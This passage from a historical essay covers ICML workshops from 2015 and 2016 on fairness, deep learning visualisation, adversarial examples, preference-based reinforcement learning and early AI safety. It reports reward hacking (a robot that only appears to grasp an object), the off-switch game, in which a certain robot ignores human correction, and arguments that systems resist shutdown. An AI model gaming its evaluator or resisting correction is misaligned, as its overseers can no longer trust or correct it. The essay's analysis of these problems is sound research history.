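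Other researchers continued to use the covariance. For instance, *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020), on learning from very few examples, took its measure of unfairness from *Fairness Constraints*.

### Moving the boundary for one group

Benjamin Fish, Jeremy Kun and Ádám Lelkes took a more direct approach in *Fair boosting*, the next paper of the afternoon. They compared four ways of making AdaBoost fairer on the census data. AdaBoost combines many simple rules, such as "more than 12 years of education", into a weighted vote. The vote's margin is a confidence score between −1 and 1, and most mistakes occur near zero, where the rules disagree.

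The method Fish and colleagues favoured uses this. It trains AdaBoost as usual, then lowers the threshold for a positive prediction by λ for the disadvantaged group. If λ is 0.1, a woman with a confidence of −0.05 gets a positive prediction and a man with the same confidence doesn't. The changed predictions are the least certain ones, so changing them should reduce accuracy relatively little. One can also choose λ after training and see how much each value reduces accuracy.

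*A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Fish, Kun and Lelkes, 2016) extended the work to other algorithms and gave these results for AdaBoost on the census data. The gap is the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions.

| Version | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified AdaBoost | 15.3% | 18.6 points |
| Shifted boundary | 18.2% | 0.1 points |
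| Random changes to women's predictions | 20.8% | 0.9 points |
| Random changes to women's training labels | 18.6% | 3.8 points |
| Simple rules chosen for low error and low bias | 18.6% | 6.8 points |

Removing almost the whole gap thus lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. *Fair boosting* claims in its abstract that the method outperformed the state of the art on this dataset. The 2016 comparison is less clear-cut, because it includes an earlier decision-tree method with an error of 16.0% and a gap of 0.9 points. Fish and colleagues replied that the decision tree's gap varied much more from run to run.

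The third row worried them more. Giving positive predictions to randomly chosen women nearly closed the gap, with lower error than some published methods, though it is obviously not a fair way to treat anyone. They compared it to closing a pay gap by giving a random group of women a raise. Someone who measures only error and the gap can't tell this method from a sensible correction.

So Fish and colleagues proposed a further test, which adds a meaningless feature to the data, a coin flip for each person, and treats everyone with one result as the protected group. It then changes 20% of that group's positive labels to negative, trains the algorithm on the altered data, and measures the share of the group's truly positive members who still get a positive prediction. On the census data, that share was about 55% with the shifted boundary, 47% with random changes to predictions and 44% with unmodified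 AdaBoost. On a small German credit dataset, random changes did slightly better than the shifted boundary, so the test doesn't always distinguish the two methods. Fish and colleagues regarded passing it as a minimum requirement, since real prejudice is rarely this simple.

The shifted boundary openly applies different standards to men and women, so it is easy to inspect, but it may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. Zafar and colleagues' classifier avoids this by not using gender when it makes a decision, but its adjustment is harder to see.

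Researchers were still working on fair boosting in 2026, when *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* proposed a method that reweights the training examples to satisfy a fairness constraint before choosing each simple rule. Boosting works because every rule beats random guessing by some margin γ, and the paper proved that the reweighting reduces this margin by at most δ = √(KL/2), where KL measures how far the weights have moved. The constraint applies to the weighted training data, so even this method does not directly guarantee that the finished classifier will be fair.

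### What counts as a loss of accuracy

Most of these comparisons plot accuracy against the gap. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, the last of the four contributed papers, Žliobaitė (2015) argued that such plots mislead when the classifiers accept different numbers of people. A classifier that accepts nobody has no gap. On the 2016 paper's version of the census data, it would also have an error of only about 24%, because most people earned less than $50,000. One published method in that paper's comparison had an error of 23%.

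Žliobaitė's remedy was to compare each classifier with what is possible at its own acceptance rate. For accuracy this means Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − R) / (1 − R),

where A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the accuracy of random guesses that accept the same share of people. For discrimination, she divided the gap by the largest gap possible, which occurs when every man gets a place before any woman does.

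About 67.5% of the people in her data were men. If a classifier accepts 20.2% of everyone and accepts only men, it accepts about 30% of the men (20.2/67.5) and none of the women. The largest possible gap is therefore about 30 points, and an actual gap of 18.3 points is 61% of that. Her results for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, were as follows.

| | Share accepted | Accuracy | Gap | Gap as share of maximum |
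|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 24.7% | | 19.9 points | 54% |
| Trained with gender | 20.2% | 84.9% | 18.3 points | 61% |
| Trained without gender | 20.1% | 84.9% | 17.6 points | 60% |
| Trained on adjusted labels | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 points | 21% |

The first classifier showed slightly less discrimination than the records by the usual measure, but more by the normalised one. Leaving out gender barely helped, because other features carried much of the same information. Adjusting the labels worked better. The least promising men with positive labels were switched to negative, and the same number of the most promising women with negative labels were switched to positive. At some acceptance rates, though, this overcorrected and favoured women.

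Zafar and colleagues had already encountered this problem. Their constraint kept pushing people into the negative class, so they had to double the penalty for misclassifying high earners. *AdaFair* (2019) later made the related criticism that fairness methods, including that of Fish and colleagues, can have good overall accuracy but perform poorly on one class when it is much rarer than the other.

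The workshop papers also made different assumptions about the labels. Žliobaitė assumed that they were correct, as when a bank's records show whether a borrower repaid a loan. On that assumption, fairness involves a real loss of accuracy. Even a perfect predictor of the census incomes would have to get about 6.5% of people wrong to equalise the rates. Fish and colleagues assumed that the labels were themselves biased, in which case only a biased classifier could match them perfectly, and some of the accuracy given up for fairness was not worth having.

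The dispute matters a great deal in predictive policing, where police use statistics to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. At the workshop, Zubin Jelveh and Michael Luca presented a paper on diagnosing why discrimination-aware classifiers lose accuracy in this setting. Arrest records depend partly on where officers patrol, so a forecast that departs from those records will score worse against them even if it predicts crime just as well.

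### Whether acceptance rates should be equal

All four papers treated equal acceptance rates as the goal, or at least as the usual one. Žliobaitė noted that enforcing equal rates regardless of people's other characteristics amounts to affirmative action, which a society may or may not want. The panellist who wrote about Montreal had said much the same about a proposal by Friedler and colleagues to rank men and women separately. The panellist supported it, arguing that if people systematically undervalue women, somebody has to correct for that.

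If the groups differ in the outcome being predicted, equal error rates may be a more natural goal. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proposed "equalised odds", which requires a classifier to have the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. That year ProPublica applied this kind of test to risk scores used in Florida courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been labelled risky. Defenders of the scores replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for either group.

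In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues showed that both sides could be right. Kleinberg had given the final keynote in Lille. Two groups of 1,000 defendants, and a test that flags some of them as dangerous, can illustrate the result.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
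| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the test catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. No algorithm can remove this difference while keeping the other two percentages as they are, because the groups reoffend at different rates. The test also flags 40% of group A and 16% of group B, so it fails the workshop papers' standard as well. A score is calibrated in every group if people with the same score have the same risk, whichever group they belong to. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) state the general result in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that a score can't be calibrated in every group and also satisfy several criteria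 about errors, unless it is perfectly accurate or the groups have equal base rates.

The theorem doesn't settle which criterion to give up. In the longer version of their paper, Zafar and colleagues say the choice depends on the labels. Equal acceptance rates are attractive when past decisions are biased and nobody knows the true outcomes, while equal error rates may suit cases where reliable outcome data exist. This division seems sensible but is hard to apply to criminal justice, where the records contain arrests and convictions rather than crimes.

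The choice of fairness measure also depends on the purpose of the decision. A court that wants to deter crime needs people to expect different treatment depending on whether they offend. Error rates determine how large that difference is, which is a reason to equalise them across groups. If the court's decisions don't affect behaviour, there is a better case for making a flag indicate the same likelihood of offending in every group.

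Chen and colleagues objected to treating the trade-off as fixed. They argued that any extra error could be disastrous in medicine or criminal justice, so one should first find out where the unfairness comes from. If a model does badly for one group because the training data include too few of its members or omit relevant variables, the remedy is to collect better data, which can reduce all the error rates and thereby the differences between groups. But unless prediction is perfect, the conflict remains wherever base rates differ.

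### Fairness, AI safety and the later conference

There is little sign that people at the Lille workshop thought of fairness and AI safety as one subject. Neither the call for papers nor the abstract in ICML's booklet mentions AI safety, and none of the workshop's organisers or invited speakers led a team with an FLI grant. Jürgen Schmidhuber was scheduled to talk about recursive self-improvement at a different workshop at two o'clock, the same time as Zafar and colleagues' slot.

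The problems had more in common than the programme suggests. Randomly changing predictions about women satisfies the requirement for equal rates, just as dumping dirt and collecting it again satisfies the robot vacuum cleaner's instructions. In both cases the system meets a requirement that its designers got wrong, which Russell and colleagues would have called a failure of validity.

FAT/ML continued every year up to its fifth edition, which FAT/ML (2018) announced for Stockholm that July. By then fairness researchers also had their own conference, FAT*, which first met for two days that February. FAccT's programme includes a paper on the cost of fairness in binary classification, close to Žliobaitė's subject, and a case study by Chouldechova and colleagues of a hotline that screens reports of child maltreatment. In another paper in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness,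 Accountability and Transparency*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, was running the conference by 2020. ACM FAT*'s *Program Schedule* (2020) lists sessions on fairness, auditing and putting ethics research into practice. The conference later changed its name to FAccT and was still running in 2026. That year, a listing by IViR, a Dutch law institute, titled *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, described it as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus.

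## The deep learning and reinforcement learning workshops, and the safety workshops of 2016

The deep learning workshop was in its second day when the fairness workshop met on 11 July. Deep learning trains neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. Cho (2015) explained in *Deep Learning Workshop at ICML 2015* that the organisers had planned two days because more than 600 people came to the previous workshop, at NIPS in December 2014.

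### What a network's units respond to

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) wrote *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* for the deep learning workshop. The paper offered two free tools for finding out what an image classifier has learned. The blog Nuit Blanche linked to the software in *#ICML2015 codes*, a post from 10 July 2015.

Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, a well-known classifier with 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It sorts pictures into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its fifth layer has 256 channels, each of which responds to certain patterns at 13 × 13 positions in the picture. The first tool draws each channel's activations (how strongly it responds at each position) as a small grey image, which changes live as the user moves in front of a webcam.

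One channel responded to faces, although ImageNet has no face class. The live display showed that it responded to a cat as well as to people. Anyone who checked only the nine training pictures that activated it most would have taken it for a detector of human faces, because all nine showed people. Another channel responded most strongly to dogs' faces, but flowers activated it too.

The webcam also exposed a weakness. Most household objects are not in ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so often none of the network's possible answers was correct. In those cases it gave no class a high probability, as one would hope, but the probabilities fluctuated with tiny changes in the input, sometimes just camera noise. Such unstable scores would make it hard to set the alarm threshold that Dietterich's project needed.

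The second tool creates a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from a random image x and repeats the step

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x),

where a is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The gradient ∂a/∂x shows how to change each pixel to raise the activation, and r is a correction that makes the picture look more natural. Without r, the process tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns that mean nothing to a person.

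Yosinski and colleagues combined four corrections. One shrinks all the pixel values, another blurs the image, a third sets faint pixels to zero, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. Measuring the contributions exactly would require running the network again with each of the 51,529 pixels removed in turn, so the tool estimates each contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient.

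They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the results. They reported that a viewer could guess a unit's class from the pictures in nearly every case. Some images had structure spanning over 100 pixels, which suggested that the network had learned more about whole objects than researchers had assumed. Many had thought that a classifier might recognise a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs.

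This evidence is weaker than it looks. Yosinski and colleagues already knew the classes, and they hand-picked many of the pictures in the paper, though they put nine pictures for every unit online. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) criticises such images as cherry-picked and heavily dependent on the starting image. The corrections also make every picture look more natural, so some of the resemblance to real objects comes from the corrections rather than the network.

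*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reused the network and compared the blur with other researchers' corrections. It was about the different types of feature that a single unit can learn, the problem the dogs and flowers had already illustrated.

### Adversarial examples

Ian Goodfellow of Google gave an invited talk on the workshop's second day. He was known for work on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. The slides, Goodfellow and Courville's *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), cover a different subject, a method in which one network produces fake data, such as pictures, while a second learns to distinguish it from real data. Each network improves by competing with the other. People had mistaken 40% of the pictures from one such system for real photographs.

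The workshop's programme still included a paper on adversarial examples, *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). It measured a classifier's robustness as the average, over all inputs, of the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision, and illustrated this measure with images that each contained a single vertical or horizontal line.

A picture of 5 × 5 pixels might show either a vertical or a horizontal line. If the line is vertical, its pixels have the value 1.02 and the background is 0.02. If it is horizontal, the values are 0.98 and −0.02. A linear classifier can add up all 25 pixels, divide by 5 and subtract 1, which gives 0.1 for every vertical line and −0.1 for every horizontal one. The classifier is always right, but only because the pictures with vertical lines are slightly brighter. Subtracting a little more than 0.02 from every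 pixel in a picture of a vertical line makes the classifier label it horizontal, though a person would see no difference.

No other linear classifier would do better. For two equally common classes, Fawzi and colleagues proved that

ρ ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ + 4M·R,

where ρ is the robustness, m₁ and m₋₁ are the average pictures of the two classes, R is the error rate and M is a limit on the size of any input. In the example, the averages are 0.2 apart, so a classifier that makes no errors can have a robustness of at most 0.1, however one trains it. A more flexible classifier that uses products of pixels can detect the line's direction. In a 2 × 2 version of the task, fooling such a classifier required a change that anyone could see.

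They also showed why testing with random noise can be misleading. For an image with 2,500 pixels, their bounds imply that random noise can be between 15 and 34 times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it flips the decision more than 1% of the time. Random noise mostly cancels out when a linear classifier adds up the pixels, but an attacker can change every pixel in the harmful direction.

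*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had used the same fact to attack neural networks. Its method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

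Researchers disagreed about what causes adversarial examples. The first paper on them had suggested that networks were too non-linear, while Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were too linear. Fawzi and colleagues were closer to Goodfellow's view and attributed the problem to classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task. But their proofs cover only linear and quadratic classifiers, so this was a conjecture for deep networks.

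### Learning from preferences, and what "optimal" means

The reinforcement learning workshop included two talks close to later work on alignment. One was Christian Wirth and Gerhard Neumann's "Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning", scheduled for Saturday. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and a badly chosen reward makes the robot vacuum cleaner dump its dirt. In preference-based learning, a person instead picks the better of two examples of behaviour. "Model-free" means the system doesn't first learn to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions.

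A common version of the method gives each example a score R and assumes that the person prefers A to B with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. The system adjusts the scores to fit the person's actual choices, then learns to behave in ways that score highly.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues applied this approach to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers later used it to train chatbots. Among a long list of earlier work, the paper cites a 2016 article by Wirth, Neumann and a co-author with the same title as the Lille talk, which shows that Christiano's team knew of the work but not that they built on it. One limit of the method that matters for safety is that the system learns what looks good to the judge. In the 2017 research, one simulated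 robot put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The Lille programme listed a Friday talk by Leike and Marcus Hutter, "On the Optimality of General Reinforcement Learners". Hutter had proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run AIXI, but some researchers treated it as a definition of ideal intelligence.

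In another paper from that summer, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend drastically on how one measures simplicity. Suppose an agent follows a routine that earns a reward of 0.5 per step. It believes that any departure has a 90% chance of ending all reward for ever and a 10% chance of earning 1 per step. The expected reward from departing is only 0.1 per step, so the agent never departs. If the belief is wrong, the agent will never find out, because nothing it sees while following the routine counts against the belief.

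The connection to safety is easier to document here because MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* (2016) includes the abstract of a talk Leike gave in June 2016, by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Leike described general reinforcement learning as a possible model for strong AI that researchers had used extensively to study safety, and again asked when an agent is optimal.

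### The panel on the future of deep learning

Max Welling, one of the organisers, moderated the hour-long panel that closed the deep learning workshop. The main account is Cho's *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (2015). Cho wrote it on a plane from scribbled notes and warned that nearly all the quotations were paraphrases. Neil Lawrence of Sheffield, one of the panellists, wrote in *Digested Thoughts on the Panel on Future of Deep Learning* that he had lost track of the details, and referred readers to Cho's summary.

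Kevin Murphy of Google called fear of AI a huge distraction from urgent problems such as climate change and inequality. He thought it was oversold speculation that needed to stop, and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Yann LeCun of Facebook agreed. The objection has some force if AI safety takes money or talent from those problems. But FLI's grant programme was small and AI safety had no session at ICML, so it could not have taken much. Murphy's argument is also of little help in judging how likely the danger is.

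LeCun added that people fear human-like AI because humans behave badly, but that this behaviour comes from human qualities other than intelligence, and an intelligent machine need not have those qualities. This is a good answer to films in which robots want revenge or power, but not to Russell and colleagues, who argued that a system has reason to resist being switched off even if it has no human emotions.

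At the 2016 colloquium, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley proposed one way around this by treating the off-switch as a game between a robot and a person. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Letting a well-informed, rational person decide is worth 6, because the person will stop the harmful action, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and the person wrongly stops it 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.5 and the robot does better by ignoring the person. The robot's willingness to accept correction therefore depends on its uncertainty about what people want.

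Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took the subject more seriously than most of the panel. He had introduced Elon Musk to AI, which may have been what alarmed Musk, and said he had since reassured him. Hassabis had also talked to Stephen Hawking for three hours and thought Hawking was now less worried. Even so, Hassabis thought people should prepare for what was coming instead of fearing it. Lawrence was more concerned about "digital oligarchy" and unequal access to data.

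Jürgen Schmidhuber, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, predicted machines as intelligent as a capuchin monkey within ten years, though Lawrence doubted that an artificial monkey would be able to climb a tree. Schmidhuber expected smart AIs to be interested mainly in each other, and not much in people. After reading the summary, he wrote to Cho that he had never said "Nothing to worry at all!" about AI. In Cho's text, that phrase sums up an answer to a different question, whether big companies would monopolise AI research. Schmidhuber explained that AIs' lack of interest in people might offer "some sort of protection" in the far future, and that in the near future companies would have strong commercial reasons to make friendly AIs. He added that somebody could also train a childlike AI to be a child soldier.

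Lack of interest seems to offer little protection. Ants on a building site would be safer if the construction firm took an interest in them.

For the last question, Cho asked the panel, mainly Hassabis, LeCun and Murphy, whether a company that built a truly working AI would hide it, either because the world wasn't ready or to make money from it. All three said it wouldn't happen like that. LeCun expected gradual progress by many scientists in companies and universities, and Hassabis couldn't imagine anyone keeping such a discovery secret. LeCun and Murphy both called *Ex Machina*, a recent film about a secretly built AI, beautiful but unrealistic. Gradual progress only partly answers the question, since a company can keep a single step secret for a while. Cho had really wanted to know who would own the crucial pieces and who would decide that, but the panel ran out of time.

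Bengio's view changed the most. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. Hassabis signed the same statement. In an April 2025 interview with the American programme *60 Minutes*, he said his two main worries were misuse and keeping control of more autonomous systems. LeCun continued to reject predictions of catastrophe, but in August 2025 he argued for building submission to humans and empathy into AI systems. That is compatible with what he said in Lille, but it suggests that a machine without human vices may still need deliberate safeguards. Lawrence's view changed the least, and in his 2024 book *The Atomic Human* he was still worried about the power of the companies that control people's data.

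### The first safety workshops

The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" took place on 23 June at ICML 2016 in New York. Its call for papers, Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), was about how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will continue to do so. It divided the subject into robustness, adaptation and monitoring.

Several of the workshop's questions had already come up in Lille, but no workshop there had connected them. The organisers asked how a system can identify bad inputs and respond cautiously, which Dietterich was working on, and what to do when a system's behaviour affects its training data, which was one of the problems Bottou had raised. They also asked how an agent should act in a radically new situation if it is uncertain about its objective, and how people can monitor a large system and intervene when it goes wrong.

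All six organisers had links to FLI's grants. Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang and Adrian Weller of Cambridge had each led a team that won a grant in 2015. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford had FLI money for a summer programme, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI, which also received a grant. In their call, the organisers wrote that they wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", adding "in the long run" to the open letter's phrase. They did not say there that grant money paid for the workshop. Three of the four grantees in the Lille booklet were organisers, and the fourth, Stefano Ermon, spoke at MIRI's colloquium three weeks before the workshop.

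Two other workshops held at the same time dealt with understanding models. Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney organised one on human interpretability in machine learning; none of them had led an FLI team. The other was ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016). Yosinski and Clune were on its programme committee, and the speakers included Christopher Olah of Google, who later became a leading interpretability researcher. Its organisers presented visualisation mainly as a way to design better networks, though they also hoped it would expose unexpected behaviour.

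"Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" met again at NIPS that December. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it, and CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2016) counts 29 papers on AI safety. David Duvenaud, who had spoken in Lille about models that explain themselves, joined Steinhardt, Liang, Weller and Hadfield-Menell as an organiser. This time Goodfellow did talk about adversarial examples, in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. The workshop returned to ICML in 2017. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* gives its themes as robustness, adaptation and awareness, which meant a system's ability to tell that its surroundings have changed or that its confidence is misplaced.

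Later ICMLs divided safety work among several workshops. ICML 2024 had separate workshops on AI safety, mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a network) and models of human feedback for alignment, and ICML 2025 had one on technical AI governance.
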